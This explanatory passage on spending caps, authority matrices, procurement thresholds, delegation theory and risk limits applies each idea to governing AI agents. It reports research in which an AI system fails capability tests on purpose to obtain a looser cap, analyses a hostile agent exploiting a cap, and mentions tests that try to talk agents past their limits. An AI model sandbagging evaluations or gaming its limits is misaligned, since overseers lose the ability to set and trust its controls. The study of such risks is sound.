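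Margin calls can have the same effect. The analyst who warned about a rush to exit also pointed out that if every bank raised its margin at once, Archegos might have to sell. That is a good reason to act early, while the breach is small and the client can still pay. In February, Archegos told Credit Suisse that it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin. The Prudential Regulation Authority listed several steps short of a close-out, including raising margin, refusing large new trades and refusing to extend swaps that were about to expire. Credit Suisse raised margin only when Archegos agreed. On March 12 it mistakenly renewed more than $13 billion of swaps, against an instruction from its risk staff, although Archegos defaulted before the old swaps would have expired.

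Price changes would cause similar trouble for an AI resource cap. The budget check described earlier, *S* + *P* + *r* ≤ *C*, works because every increase in the total has to pass it. If an agent has rented servers at a price that varies with demand, its commitments can rise above the cap without any new request for the software to refuse. The owner could prepare by setting money aside, as a lender does with initial margin, or by deciding which servers the agent must give up first. Giving up a server may also destroy a job that is nearly finished.

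## How do organizations limit what an employee may spend?

Spending authority usually caps each commitment separately, while position limits and credit limits cap a running total. An employee who can approve purchases of up to $5,000 can approve ten of them in a day and still have the same authority the next day, so a separate budget has to limit the total. The ceiling on each purchase determines who must review it before the organization is bound by it.

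### A small authority matrix

A company with a few hundred employees might use this authority matrix. (The figures are invented.)

| Role | Purchase within the budget | Purchase outside the budget | Lease or multiyear contract, total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | $5,000 | None | None |
| Department head | $50,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Finance director | $500,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
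| Chief executive | $2 million | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Board | Anything larger | Anything larger | Anything larger |

Suppose the project manager wants software that costs $3,000 a month on a three-year contract. Each bill is below her $5,000 ceiling, but signing would commit the company to $108,000, so she needs the finance director's approval. If the limits in the matrix applied to each payment instead of the total commitment, she could sign the contract herself.

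A department head who goes on leave may pass her authority to a deputy. Companies commonly want this in writing, with an end date, and don't let the deputy pass the authority on. The deputy can't receive more authority than the department head has. Ye and Tan's rule for AI agents is similar, but an agent gives a helper part of its own budget and can no longer spend that part itself. A department head who gives two deputies her $50,000 limit still has that limit herself, so three people can each approve purchases of up to $50,000, and only the department's budget limits the total.

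### Ordering, receiving and paying

Dividing purchasing among several employees makes it harder for one of them to invent a supplier and pay it $4,900 a month. One employee places the order, another confirms that the goods arrived, and a third pays the invoice after checking it against the order and the delivery record, a check known as three-way matching.

Suppose a company orders 40 laptops at $1,200 each, for $48,000. The warehouse records 38 laptops, and the supplier bills for 40 at $1,250, or $50,000. The accounts clerk pays for 38 at the agreed price, or $45,600, and queries the other $4,400. This check works only if the records are independent. A buyer who also signs for deliveries can sign for laptops that never arrived. Many companies pay without a query if the difference is small, because investigating it would cost more than it saved. A supplier who learns that the tolerance is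 2 percent can add 1 percent to every bill.

Companies often require dual approval for large payments. One employee enters the transfer and another releases it, so a thief needs an accomplice. Dual approval is weaker against honest mistakes, because the second employee may look at the same screen and trust that the first one checked it.

### American federal purchasing

The American government combines a limit on total spending with limits on individual officials. Congress sets the total by appropriating money for each purpose. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than the amount available, or to commit money before Congress has appropriated it, unless another law allows it. Signing a contract counts as committing money, even if the bill arrives much later. In the nineteenth century, departments used up their money early and then asked for more, and Congress felt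 obliged to honor the contracts they had signed, so a limit on payments alone would not have solved the problem.

An official who violates the Act can face discipline. A knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, though prosecutions are extremely rare. Agencies must also report violations to the president and Congress.

In the U.S. federal government, each contracting officer has a warrant, a certificate that authorizes the officer to sign contracts and states any limit on that authority. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) put the number of contracting officers at over 35,000. A supplier generally can't hold the government to a promise that exceeded an official's authority, although a more senior official may ratify it afterward. Private companies have less protection. If a company lets an employee appear to have authority,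 a court may enforce a contract the employee signed, even if it exceeded an internal limit the supplier didn't know about.

The size of a purchase also determines the procedure. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, adjusts the thresholds for inflation every five years. The latest adjustment, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000 on October 1, 2025. Officials can usually make a micro-purchase without asking for competing quotes, and they can work from informal quotes for purchases between the two thresholds. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, they normally have to write an evaluation plan and score formal proposals, and losing bidders can protest. However, simplified procedures can cover commercial products up to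 $9 million.

A contract awarded without full and open competition needs a written justification, and the approvals it requires are an example of an authority matrix. These are the approval thresholds in effect since October 2025.

| Value of the contract | Who approves the justification |
|---|---|
| Up to $900,000 | The contracting officer |
| $900,000 to $20 million | The buying organization's competition advocate |
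| $20 million to $90 million ($150 million at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard) | The head of the buying organization |
| Anything larger | The agency's senior procurement executive |

Federal rules have long banned officials from splitting a purchase to avoid the full procedures, for example by signing two $250,000 contracts for $500,000 of equipment. *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the purchasing rules, forbids officials to divide a requirement above the threshold for simplified procedures "merely to permit use" of them. The FAR Council issued this version as model text for agencies (Edwards, 2025, *FAR Council Issues Model Deviation Text for Simplified Acquisition Procedures*).

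The word "merely" makes the ban on splitting purchases hard to automate. An office that buys $250,000 of furniture in May and another $250,000 in September may have split one purchase, or it may have needed more furniture because it rented another floor over the summer. A program can add up the contracts, but someone has to find out why the office made two purchases.

The threshold may soon rise again. In July 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed that Congress raise it to $500,000, according to Mondaq's *GSA And OMB Propose Legislative Changes To Advance The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

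### What officials do near a threshold

Officials can avoid a threshold without splitting a purchase, by buying slightly less or estimating a lower price. Economists look for this by counting contracts of each size. An excess of contracts just below the threshold, compared with the pattern for larger and smaller contracts, suggests that officials adjusted the amounts. Economists call this excess bunching.

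*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a Czech reform of July 2006 that let public bodies hand-pick bidders, which they couldn't do before. An official could invite five or more firms of her choice if the contract's anticipated value was below a threshold, which for construction was 20 million crowns, or about $1 million. The official's own agency estimated that value under loose standards, and the winning firm could charge more than the estimate.

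The data covered over 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. Palguta (2016), *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules*, contains an earlier version of the study that reports the calculation in detail. Palguta and Pertold fitted a smooth curve to the number of contracts at each value, leaving out a narrow band just below the threshold, and used the curve to predict how many contracts should have fallen in that band. After the reform, they found 581 more construction contracts than predicted, 501 more for services and 282 more for goods. Together these made up about 11 percent of all contracts that officials awarded through the new procedure. They found no statistically significant bunching in 2005, so a habit of choosing round numbers is unlikely to explain the result.

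Contracts that officials seem to have manipulated were three times as likely to go to a firm with anonymous owners. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever physically held them, so an official could secretly own part of a firm she had invited to bid. This pattern is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove corruption in any particular case. The data also didn't cover the quality of the work or later changes to the contracts, so they can't show how much the public lost overall.

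Carril found bunching in the United States too, but his other results were more favorable to the officials. He used federal contract records from 2006 to 2016, excluding research contracts and standing agreements for repeated orders. The simplified acquisition threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal year 2011, and the bunching moved with it.

The spike doesn't seem to come from offices splitting large purchases into smaller ones. It looked almost the same among offices that had bought from a given firm only once in the year, and among those that had bought a given product only once. After the threshold rose, the offices that had bunched most before the change signed more contracts near the thresholds, relative to other offices. If they had been splitting large purchases, they would have needed fewer contracts.

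Carril estimated the overall effect by using contracts far from either threshold to predict how many there would have been at each size if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. He concluded that raising it produced over 4,000 extra contracts a year, worth about $546 million after allowing for changes in contract size. Under the lower threshold, some offices had apparently given up purchases that weren't worth the paperwork.

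Carril found that government contracts under stricter rules, which allowed less discretion, performed worse on a set of measures that included delays, cost overruns and terminations. These measures describe how well a contract was carried out, not whether the government got good value, but they were correlated with ratings of service quality in a sample of information technology contracts.

Carril then built a model to weigh the cost of the rules against the waste they prevent. In the model, a misaligned official overpays unless the rules stop her, but the rules cost an average of $12,800 per contract in red tape and prevent good officials from using their judgment. He estimated that officials who shared the government's goals handled more than 82 percent of contracts, and that the best threshold was $345,000. The present threshold is close to this at $350,000, although because of inflation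 it buys less than it would have during his study.

The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and shouldn't be taken as a precise target. But it agrees with the economic theory of caps, in which a principal should allow more discretion to an agent whose goals are closer to its own. The theory may also help explain why, in studies Carril cites, discretion improved results in Pakistan and Italy but worsened them in Hungary. An organization that sets a ceiling for an AI agent would need a similar estimate of how often the agent's choices serve its owner.

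Bunching is also a useful warning sign. If an AI agent needs approval above $5,000 and half its purchases cost between $4,900 and $5,000, the owner should review those purchases, even though each one is within the limit.

### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. The bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay all the outstanding principal, according to Midpage (2022), a summary of the case. The principal wasn't due for another three years.

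Citibank required three people to approve the kind of payment at issue in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. One person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave final approval. The first two worked for an outside contractor. The district court's 2021 opinion, available on Justia, describes what the three did.

1. Revlon was restructuring part of the loan, and Citibank's software, Flexcube, couldn't process the interest payment on its own. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan.
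2. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, they had to redirect it to an internal account. This meant filling in three fields on the screen.
3. The first employee filled in only one of them. All three people believed that this was enough, and the manager approved the payment.
4. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning wasn't surprising.

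The three approvals gave little more protection than one, because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. A ceiling on transaction size might not have helped either, since the staff had deliberately entered a full repayment and expected a large number. A hard limit on the cash leaving the bank, set at the $7.8 million of interest, would have stopped the payment whatever the staff believed about the three fields.

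Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others kept roughly $500 million, and the district court ruled that they could keep it. The payments had matched what Revlon owed to the penny, and their size made them look deliberate to the lenders, since no bank had ever made a mistake of this size or kind, as far as the court could tell. The ruling didn't stand, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes. An appeals court overturned it in September 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a case record that continues to 2022.

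### Giving an AI agent an employee's authority

In 2026, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton argued on the firm's Data Blog that companies should govern AI agents much as they govern employees. They reason that a company has the same legal obligations whether it gives a task to an employee or to a program, so it should decide in advance what each agent may do, which actions need human approval, and what will happen if the agent exceeds its authority.

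The distinction between access and authority is central to their proposal. Access is what the computer system lets an agent do, and authority is what the company has permitted it to do. An assistant who knows her manager's card number may have access to $50,000 of credit but authority to spend only $500 on office supplies. Citibank's staff had access to nearly $900 million, but authority to send the lenders only $7.8 million.

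Employers tolerate a wide gap between an employee's access and authority because most employees know the rules and don't want to lose their jobs. Muruaga argued that for an AI agent, an instruction alone is not a control. Chandrasekhar and colleagues recommend backing written instructions with permissions, approval gates, monitoring and logs. In an example from PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance*, an agent can compare invoices and flag discrepancies but can't release funds without escalating the request. The company has narrowed the agent's access to match its authority and separated checking invoices from paying them.

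The proposal also calls for regular tests of any agent with significant authority. Testers would try to talk the agent into exceeding its limits and check whether it waits for approval when it should. If an agent exceeds its authority, the company could restrict its permissions, retrain or reconfigure it, suspend it, or retire it. These steps resemble employee discipline, but they are useful for preventing a repeat. The threat of retirement can't be relied on to deter an AI agent the way the threat of dismissal deters an employee.

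Separation of duties may protect a company less when one AI agent places orders and another approves them. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistake, as Citibank's three approvers did. They might also place and approve thousands of purchases in the time an employee takes to approve one. A cap on each purchase would then do little to limit total spending, and the company would need an overall budget that its payment software enforces.

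## When is a cap a good way to control a better-informed agent?

Whoever sets a spending ceiling doesn't know how large each need will be, so the ceiling will block some purchases that the organization needs. Economists study this trade-off as the delegation problem. The principal can't see the facts that determine the right action and can't pay the agent for results. It can only choose which actions to permit, and the agent then picks the one it prefers.

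*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) credits the economist Bengt Holmström with defining the delegation problem in 1977. He worked out examples in which the agent may choose any action within a single interval, such as any amount up to a cap. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, also credits him with showing that the principal should give more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own.

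### The best cap in the standard case

Suppose a department needs between $0 and $100,000 of new equipment each year, with every amount in that range equally likely. The department head knows how much it needs, but the company doesn't. She always wants to spend $20,000 more than the department needs.

All amounts are in units of $100,000. Let *t* be the right amount, *a* the amount she spends and *b* her bias, which is 0.2. The company loses (*a* − *t*)², and she loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Because the losses are squared, an error of $20,000 is four times as bad as an error of $10,000. Without a cap she spends *t* + *b*, so the company loses *b*², or 0.040, every time.

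With a cap *c*, she spends *t* + *b* if the cap allows it and *c* otherwise. Finding the best cap takes four steps.

1. She stays below the cap when *t* is less than *c* − *b*. This happens with probability *c* − *b*, and costs the company *b*² each time.
2. Otherwise she spends exactly *c*, and the company loses (*c* − *t*)². Integrating this over *t* from *c* − *b* to 1 gives [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.
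3. The expected loss is therefore (*c* − *b*)*b*² + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3. Its derivative with respect to *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*.
4. With that cap, the expected loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

The best cap for the department head is $80,000, which reduces the expected loss from 0.040 to about 0.029. This cap binds whenever the department needs more than $60,000, and the average need in those cases is also $80,000. Amador and Bagwell show that the best cap generally equals the average need in the cases where it binds.

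| Bias | Best cap | Share of cases in which the cap binds | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The cap should get tighter as the head's aims move away from the company's. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is $50,000 and she always spends all of it. The company could have chosen that amount without her, so delegation has no value. The formula for the cap doesn't apply to larger biases, for which the best cap stays at $50,000. If the company ignored her and always spent $50,000, its loss would be 0.083. Letting her spend without a cap leads to a larger loss than that once her bias passes about 0.29, but letting her decide under the best cap leads to a smaller one as long as her bias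 is below 0.5.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply this model to AI agents and derive the same cap. In their version, *t* could be the right treatment for a disease or the right patch for a software flaw, and the cap could be "a spending, tool-use, or authorization limit". They call the model deliberately stylized.

### Overspending below the cap

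The cap corrects only the largest requests. In the 60 percent of cases below it, the department head still overspends by the full $20,000. Those cases account for 0.024 of the remaining loss of 0.029, or more than four-fifths.

A more complicated list of permitted amounts wouldn't help. Suppose the company also banned amounts between $50,000 and $60,000. If the head wanted to spend $52,000, she would spend $50,000 instead, which is closer to what the department needs. But if she wanted to spend $58,000, she would spend $60,000, which is further from it. She would overspend by the same amount on average, but her errors would vary more, so the expected loss would rise. The standard case meets Amador and Bagwell's conditions for a cap to be the best permitted set. The company has to accept some overspending below the cap if it wants to use what she knows.

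Amador and Bagwell also consider a rule that lets the agent take larger amounts after going through a wasteful procedure. In the standard case, this doesn't improve on the cap either. An authority matrix differs because the superior who reviews a large request may learn something about it.

The company could remove the overspending if it could charge her 2*b* for every unit she spent. She would then minimize (*a* − *t* − *b*)² + 2*ba*, and her best choice would be *t*. The standard problem rules out such payments, as many organizations and laws do. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an AI agent's designer may be able to adjust its rewards at no monetary cost, which makes this correction more plausible for AI than for employees. But the designer would have to know the bias or get the agent to reveal it.

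Amador and Bagwell mainly apply their model to trade agreements, in which governments promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings. Many countries set tariffs well below their ceilings. This is normal in the model, because a government needs the extra room only when domestic industries press it hard for protection. Unused room below a cap therefore isn't evidence that the cap is too loose.

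### When needs are uneven

If large needs are much rarer than small ones, banning a band of middle amounts can help, because it pushes more requests down than up. With a constant bias *b*, Amador and Bagwell's condition for allowing every amount below the cap reduces to *f*(*t*) + *b f*′(*t*) ≥ 0, where *f* is the probability density of needs. For the department head, such a ban would help only if the density fell somewhere by more than about 5 percent for each extra $1,000.

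A plain cap can also fail when a few needs are far larger than the rest. Suppose the department occasionally has to replace a $1 million machine. The company could allow the department head to spend either any amount up to $80,000 or exactly $1 million. A head who needs $100,000 would rather spend $80,000 than $1 million, so she would choose the larger amount only when she needs the machine.

These problems fade as the bias shrinks. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) finds that permitting a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) finds that the best permitted set has a different structure when needs come in only a few sizes, but that it approaches Holmström's as the number of sizes grows.

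The company also has to know roughly how likely each need is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that a principal without this knowledge may do best to choose the permitted set at random. If the bias is harmful enough, every set the principal might draw includes a default action and excludes a range of actions just above that default.

### When the bias changes or is unknown

If the agent tends to spend too little, the principal needs a spending minimum instead of a cap. If the agent wants to spend too much when needs are large and too little when they are small, the principal may need both.

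How strongly the agent responds to the facts matters more. The department head wants an extra dollar for every extra dollar the department needs. By Amador and Bagwell's conditions, if she wanted less than 50 cents for each extra dollar of need, a plain cap would no longer be the best way to give her discretion, even if all needs were equally likely. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, had already found that with enough disagreement, a slightly larger need can make the permitted amount jump under the best rule.

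In the extreme case, the agent wants as much as possible whatever the facts are, so it always spends up to the cap. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, point out that letting the agent choose any amount within an interval then extracts none of its information. The cap still limits the damage the agent can do.

A principal that doesn't know how biased the agent is gains nothing by offering a menu of caps, because any agent that wants to spend more would choose the loosest one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single cap is best in their model, provided it is at least as high as the largest possible bias. That cap is 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), where *m* is the average bias and *v* is its variance. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is about 0.78, slightly tighter than the 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2. Tanner's *Optimal Delegation Under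 Unknown Bias* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for any principal to whom large errors matter much more than small ones.

Bergemann and colleagues also let the bias depend on how capable an AI system is. A developer tests the system and sets its cap according to the score. The system can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one beyond its abilities. If more capable systems are less biased, the developer can raise the cap with the score and do as well as if it knew everything about the system. If more capable systems are more biased, the developer would like to lower the cap as scores rise, but a capable system could then get a higher cap by failing, so testing gives the developer no advantage over a single cap for every system.

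An agent that wants to harm the principal is a much worse problem than one that likes to spend. Under the $80,000 cap, a hostile department head would spend nothing when the department needed $100,000 and $80,000 when it needed nothing. The expected loss would be about 0.46, more than five times the loss from ignoring her. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how the designer of an AI that may be helpful or hostile should restrict both information and discretion to bound the damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate to a misaligned AI in a particular context, but that delegating in every context requires near-perfect alignment. A cap that suits one task is therefore poor evidence about what to allow in others.

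### More than one decision

The standard case has a single decision, but suppose the department head makes ten such purchases and knows all ten needs before she spends anything. The company could replace her ten caps with one budget of $500,000, the average total need. She can't add $20,000 to every purchase and stay within the budget unless the total need is unusually low. She does best by giving each purchase what it needs and then spreading the difference between the budget and the total need evenly, adding no more than $20,000 to any purchase. If the total need is $450,000, she adds $5,000 to each purchase. If it is $550,000, she takes $5,000 off each.

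The company's expected loss per purchase is then at most 1/120, or about 0.008, compared with 0.029 under ten separate caps. This is a strong argument for a cap on the total, but it depends on the ten needs being independent. If they rise and fall together, the budget can be much too large one year and much too small the next, and the loss can be larger than under separate caps.

A decision can also have several dimensions, such as a machine's price, speed and delivery date. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) extends the delegation problem to such decisions. The principal chooses which combinations to permit, and setting a separate ceiling on each dimension is only one way to do this.

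### When the agent has to find out the facts

The department head in the standard case knows what the department needs without investigating. If she had to investigate, and the company couldn't see whether she had, the cap would also affect how much effort she put into finding out. Ball and Gao (2024) show that the best set of permitted choices may then have a cap with a gap below it. The gap rules out the middling choices that would suit an agent who hadn't investigated, which gives her a reason to find out whether the need is large or small. The gap is unnecessary if the best cap already excludes the choice she would favor without investigating.

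This result depends on what the agent is choosing. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) study a setting in which no action is safe for an uninformed agent. Banning an action would make the agent learn more but would also rule out that action when it was the right one, and the principal does at least as well by permitting every action.

Every version of the model also assumes that the principal can observe and enforce the amount. If the department head could lease equipment without recording it, the $80,000 cap would limit only what she recorded.

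### When the principal can't keep its word

The company also has to stick to its rule after it sees her request, even though it has a reason to give her less than she asks for below the cap. If she asks for $50,000, the company can work out that the department needs $30,000, and would prefer to give her only that. But if she expects the cut, she will ask for more, and the company can no longer work out the need from her request.

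*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to describe what happens when the principal can't commit at all. The agent can then credibly report only a rough range. With a bias of 0.2, the department head could tell the company only whether the need was above or below $10,000. The company's expected loss would be about 0.061, more than the 0.040 from letting her spend without a cap.

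A principal that deals with such requests repeatedly can do better, because breaking its word once would make later agents less candid. Alonso and Matouschek (2007) found that when the principal can only partly commit to a rule, a cap is still the best rule for small biases and any smooth distribution of needs.

Refusing to raise the cap takes less restraint. When the department head reaches $80,000, the company knows only that the need is between $60,000 and $100,000. The average need in that range is $80,000, so the company has no reason to give her more. Her asking for more shouldn't change that, since she would want more wherever the need fell in that range. The company would need evidence she couldn't supply at will, such as an independent engineer's report.

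*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) finds a related problem when a program acts on the preferences that its user reports. The user has a reason to lie if a guardrail blocks the best action for them when they answer honestly, but would allow it if they answered differently. If a spending limit depends on how users describe a task, some will learn to describe it as whatever kind of task has the higher limit.

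## In what unit should a limit be written?

The department head's cap was in dollars spent, which anyone with access to the accounts can add up. A trader's risk has no obvious unit. A bank can limit the face value of what she holds (a notional limit), the amount she loses when a price moves slightly (a sensitivity limit), the loss a model predicts for a bad day (a value-at-risk, or VaR, limit), or the loss she would suffer in a specified disaster (a stress-loss limit). The same portfolio can look large by one measure and small by another, so a trader who wants to take more risk can look for positions whose risk the bank's chosen measure understates.

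### One portfolio, four measures

Suppose a trader holds $100 million of ten-year government bonds and is short $400 million of two-year bonds. A bond's price falls when its yield, the annual return it offers a buyer, rises. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. In this example, the duration is 8 for the ten-year bonds and 1.9 for the two-year bonds. Traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

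If all yields rise by the same amount, the trader loses on the ten-year bonds and gains almost as much on the short position. She is betting on the gap between the two yields and loses if ten-year yields rise relative to two-year yields.

| Measure | Result for this portfolio |
|---|---|
| Gross notional | $500 million |
| Net sensitivity | $4,000 per basis point |
| 99% one-day VaR, if all yields move together | $56,000 |
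| 99% one-day VaR, if the correlation is 0.9 | $490,000 |
| Stress loss, if ten-year yields rise and two-year yields fall by 50 basis points | $7.8 million |

### Notional and sensitivity

The bank calculates gross notional just by adding up the face values on its list of trades, so two people working from that list will get the same answer.

Notional can overstate risk, as in the earlier option example, but it can also understate it. Under a limit of $500 million, the trader could close her short position and hold $500 million of ten-year bonds instead. The notional would stay the same, but each basis-point move in yields would now gain or lose her $400,000, a hundred times as much as before.

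A sensitivity limit accounts for this difference. A bond position's sensitivity to a one-basis-point change in yield is its value × duration × 0.0001, which is $80,000 for the ten-year bonds and $76,000 for the two-year bonds. One position loses when yields rise and the other gains, so the net sensitivity is $4,000. To calculate this, the bank needs current prices and durations, which change as yields move and the bonds age.

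Netting the sensitivities of two-year and ten-year bonds assumes that both yields move by the same amount. Suppose the bank limits net sensitivity to $5,000 per basis point. The trader could buy $1 billion of ten-year bonds and short $4.2 billion of two-year bonds, which would bring her net sensitivity down to $2,000. But she would lose about ten times as much as before if the yields moved apart. To prevent this, banks can set a separate limit for each maturity, so that a position in one doesn't cancel a position in the other.

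Sensitivity also measures only the effect of small moves. A trader who sells options can arrange her positions so that a one-point move costs her almost nothing but a ten-point move ruins her, because the sensitivity grows as the price moves. And a bank can't meaningfully add together sensitivities to different things. If one desk loses $4,000 for each basis point on yields and another loses $4,000 for each 1 percent fall in share prices, the bank can't tell which desk is riskier without knowing how much yields and share prices usually move.

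### Value-at-risk

VaR combines sensitivities with an estimate of how much prices move. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) defines it as the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability α over a given period. In symbols, P(loss ≤ VaR) = 1 − α. For a 99 percent VaR, α is 0.01.

Suppose that each yield's daily change has a standard deviation of 6 basis points and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

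1. The daily gain or loss on the ten-year bonds has a standard deviation of 6 × $80,000, or $480,000. For the two-year bonds it is 6 × $76,000, or $456,000.
2. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is √(480,000² + 456,000² − 2ρ × 480,000 × 456,000), where ρ is the correlation between the two yields.
3. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1 percent of the time, so the 99 percent VaR is 2.33 times the result of step 2.

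Everything now depends on ρ.

| Correlation | 99% one-day VaR |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | $56,000 |
| 0.99 | $164,000 |
| 0.95 | $349,000 |
| 0.90 | $490,000 |

The VaR nearly triples when the correlation drops from 1 to 0.99. A bank estimates the correlation from past prices, and the estimate can easily be wrong by more than 0.01. A trader who wants more room under a VaR limit can therefore look for pairs of assets that have moved together recently, whether or not they will continue to. She can also wait for a calm period. If the bank's data show daily moves of 3 basis points instead of 6, she can double her portfolio without raising its VaR, but she will then lose twice as much if the old volatility returns.

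VaR still has advantages. It expresses bonds, shares and currencies in the same unit, so a bank can compare desks that trade different things. It also accounts for offsetting positions. A dealer who hedges a swap she has sold to a customer doubles her gross notional, although the hedge reduces her risk. A tight notional limit would therefore give her a reason not to hedge.

A bank can also check its VaR against its actual losses. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a 99 percent VaR two or three times. If they exceed it twelve times, something is wrong with the model. According to Basak and Shapiro, regulators let large banks use VaR from 1998 to determine how much capital to hold against market losses. Potential future exposure, which Credit Suisse used for Archegos, is a similar estimate of what a client might owe.

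### Why VaR can penalize diversification

VaR does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 1 percent of cases. Suppose a bank has $20 million to lend. Each borrower independently has a 0.8 percent chance of defaulting, and the bank loses the whole loan if that borrower defaults.

If the bank lends all $20 million to one borrower, it has a 99.2 percent chance of losing nothing, so its 99 percent VaR is zero. If it lends $10 million to each of two borrowers, the chance that at least one defaults is about 1.6 percent, so the VaR is $10 million. Dividing the money makes a loss of the full $20 million much less likely, but a VaR limit of $5 million would force the bank to lend it all to one borrower.

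Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have.

- If one portfolio never does worse than another, its measured risk is no higher.
- Adding a sum of cash reduces the risk by that sum.
- Doubling every position doubles the risk.
- The risk of two portfolios together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. Mathematicians call this subadditivity.

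They called a measure coherent if it had all four properties. VaR can violate the last one, as it does for the two loans, so it isn't coherent.

The same failure makes it hard to divide a VaR limit among desks. In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath pointed out that a firm can't use VaR to allocate risk limits among its activities. If two desks each make one of the $10 million loans, each has a VaR of zero and complies with any limit, but the bank as a whole has a VaR of $10 million. Notional limits don't have this problem, because if ten desks each stay below $50 million, the bank stays below $500 million.

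The loan example depends on a large, rare loss. The problem doesn't arise for the bond portfolio under the normal distribution used above, because VaR is then proportional to the standard deviation, which is subadditive.

### Why a VaR limit can make the worst losses larger

The result for the loans was an accident of arithmetic, but a trader may also choose her positions with the limit in mind. Basak and Shapiro modeled an investor who wants the best return she can get while keeping her VaR below a ceiling. She buys protection against moderate losses but leaves herself exposed to the worst ones, because only the moderate losses count toward the limit.

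In a simplified example, a fund has three possible outcomes over the next year, and its manager must keep the 99 percent VaR at or below $10 million.

| Outcome | Probability | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | Gains $8 million | Gains $8 million |
| Bad | 9% | Loses $15 million | Loses $10 million |
| Disastrous | 1% | Loses $30 million | Loses $45 million |

To meet the limit, the fund needs $5 million more in the bad outcome. Suppose protection against that outcome costs 15 cents for each dollar it pays out, or $750,000 in total. The fund can raise that money by selling $15 million of disaster protection at 5 cents per dollar. That price is high for something that pays out only one time in a hundred, because investors value money most when everyone is losing it. The fund now loses more than $10 million only 1 percent of the time, as the limit requires,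 but in a disaster it loses 50 percent more than it would have without the limit.

In Basak and Shapiro's full model, the investor also gives up some of her gains in good outcomes, but the result for disasters is the same. Whatever her wealth or taste for risk, she leaves unprotected the outcomes that are most expensive to insure, up to a total probability of exactly α. In the model, if many investors work under VaR limits, the stock market becomes more volatile when falling and less volatile when rising.

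The model assumes that the investor can buy or sell protection against any outcome, which real markets don't fully allow. It also applies the limit only to her wealth on the final date, whereas banks recalculate VaR daily. Armstrong and Brigo, who also criticize VaR, mention earlier research in which VaR limits worked better when the bank kept recalculating them with new information. Basak and Shapiro's result is therefore best read as describing the incentive, not as estimating how much banks lose because of it.

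### Expected shortfall

Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. In their model, an investor under such a limit loses less in bad outcomes than she would with no limit. Bank regulators later took a similar approach. In 2012 and 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, endorsed expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

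At 99 percent, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. For the bond portfolio with a correlation of 0.9, it is about $561,000, compared with a VaR of $490,000. The difference is larger for the loans. A $20 million loan to one borrower has an expected shortfall of $16 million, and splitting the money between two borrowers lowers that to about $10.1 million. Expected shortfall is coherent, so it never penalizes diversification the way VaR did.

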